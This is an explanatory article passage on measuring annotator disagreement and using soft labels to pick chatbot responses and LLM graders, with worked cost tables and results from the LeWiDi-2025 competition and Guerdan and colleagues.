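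|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 points | Yes |
| 30% | 0.87 | 30 points | No |
| 90% | 0.98 | 30 points | Yes |
| 99% | 1.85 | 39 points | Yes |

Suppose three of five annotators choose one label and two choose the other. One classifier assigns the majority label a probability of 99%, and another assigns it 30%. Accuracy against the majority label counts the first classifier as right and the second as wrong. Cross-entropy against the annotators' split ranks the second higher, because the first assigned only 1% to a label that two of the five annotators chose.

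Cross-entropy penalizes the predictions of 30% and 90% differently, even though they are equally far from the target. It also gives a perfect prediction a penalty of 0.67 here but 0 on a unanimous conversation, so a classifier looks worse on a test set with more disputed cases even if it predicts every split exactly. Subtracting 0.67, the lowest possible value for this conversation, removes the penalty on a perfect prediction. The result, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 for the perfect prediction and 0.31 for the prediction of 90%.

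The organisers of a competition on learning from disagreement dropped cross-entropy for similar reasons (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). For yes-or-no labels they used the Manhattan distance, which adds the gap for "yes" to the gap for "no". Predictions of 30% and 90% for the man would both score 0.6. The Manhattan distance is easier to interpret than cross-entropy, but it penalises a prediction of 99% only slightly more than one of 90%, and a safety team might want a larger penalty for overconfidence.

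### Choosing a response

However a developer records the disagreement, a deployed system still has to choose how to respond when the man writes again, even if it carries on as before. A soft label can help with that choice if the developer also estimates how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose the system can carry on as usual, gently ask him what makes the chatbot easier to talk to than people, or limit how long he can use it. Each option gets an invented harm score. If he is dependent, carrying on scores 10, asking scores 5 because it may not be enough, and limiting scores 3. If he isn't, carrying on scores 0, asking scores 1 because the question is slightly annoying, and limiting scores 15 because it takes away something harmless that he enjoys. An option's expected harm is the average of its two scores, weighted by the share of annotators on each side. If 60% of annotators judge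 him dependent, the expected harm of asking is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

| Response | Expected cost at 5% "yes" | At 60% "yes" | At 98% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.5 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Ask a gentle question | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Limit use | 14.4 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

With these costs, the best response is to carry on below about 17%, ask between 17% and 87.5%, and limit use above 87.5%. The man is at 60%, so the system should ask. A majority vote would have turned the 60% into a "yes", and a system that treated that "yes" as certain would have limited his use, at more than twice the expected cost of asking. The plausible range for five votes, from 15% to 95%, overlaps all three bands, so a company shouldn't restrict anyone based on such a small panel.

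The calculation also involves value judgements. If the annotators disagree about facts, such as how often he sees his friends, 60% is a rough probability that he is dependent. If they disagree about values, 60% is the share of people who would disapprove, and the calculation gives each person's view equal weight. The costs are value judgements too. An annotator who thinks companies should not ask about a man's friendships would set the cost of the question well above 1. Guerdan and colleagues likewise regard choosing the cut-off for action as a policy decision rather than a statistical one.

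Graduated responses make mistakes less harmful, though they don't remove these choices. A question is easy to ignore, and it is the only one of the three responses that gathers missing facts. Jafari and colleagues suggest using expert disagreement as a signal for a system to behave more cautiously or refer the case to a person. Referral is worthwhile if the reviewer has more information than the annotators had, but otherwise it only adds a sixth opinion. Jafari and colleagues also warn that strict limits may discourage overreliance but can drive away people who have no other support.

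### Whether these methods beat majority vote

Training on each annotator's labels can improve a classifier even if the developer wants only a yes or a no, though the direct evidence for this is limited. Röttger and colleagues cite work on detecting abusive language in which models trained this way did better than models trained on a single label combined from all the annotators, even at predicting that combined label.

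The 2025 competition had fifteen teams and two tasks, predicting soft labels and predicting individual annotators' labels. The datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another, but none concerned safety. The organisers compared the teams' systems with random guessing and with always giving the most common answer, but not with a model trained on majority labels, so the results don't show how much the teams gained by keeping the disagreement.

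On irony, the best system's predictions of the share of annotators who answered "ironic" were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most common answer. The improvement is small, but much of the remaining error may come from small panels. If 30% of all possible annotators would call a text ironic, the share in a random panel of five would differ from 30% by 17 points on average, so even a system that correctly predicted 30% would appear to be off by that much.

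How well systems predicted individual annotators' labels depended on the dataset. For irony, which had 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. On whether one sentence follows from another, where the same four people labeled the whole dataset and explained their answers, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. This suggests that a safety team should use the same few annotators throughout and ask them for reasons. The gain might be smaller on new conversations, which have no written explanations yet. The tests also didn't cover new annotators, since everyone in them had appeared in the training data.

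The three best teams overall predicted the individual annotators first and then combined the predictions into soft labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which predicted each annotator's labels by showing a language model examples of that annotator's earlier ones. The winning team found that such examples helped greatly, while age, gender and other background details made almost no difference. Another team, with a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. On the whole, annotators' past labels seem to predict their next ones better than their backgrounds do.

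Guerdan and colleagues studied the related problem of choosing which language model should grade a chatbot's replies. Developers usually pick the model that agrees most often with the majority label. Using five models and a public dataset of comments rated for toxicity, the researchers found that this method could lead developers to choose a model that performed 34% worse than the best available. They measured performance by how often a model made the same decision as human raters to allow or suppress a comment.

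The 34% depends on an assumption. The dataset recorded one answer per rater, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it as reasonable. If none would, the usual method picks the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matches the raters' decisions 61% of the time. If 30% would, the method still picks Sonnet, which then matches 55% of decisions, while Mistral Small matches 84%. The researchers argue that 30% is plausible because two of the models gave answers implying at least that much. The other three implied between 4% and 11%, and none of these figures comes from people.

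Mistral Small's results also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model flags nearly every comment. It matched 6% of decisions under the first assumption and 100% when the assumed share was 40%, and a model like that does best when nearly every comment counts as toxic. The alternatives to majority vote weren't reliably better either, since one measure based on response sets picked Mistral Small in the case where it matched 6% of decisions. The study is good evidence that the choice of model can depend on how a developer handles ambiguous cases, but it doesn't show that any one measure is best.

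In simulations, the researchers found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of model more than switching to a better measure did. One rating per item was about as good as three if annotators could mark both answers as reasonable. Adding that option is probably the cheapest improvement available to a team labelling emotional dependence, and the team doesn't have to decide in advance whether disagreement is a defect.
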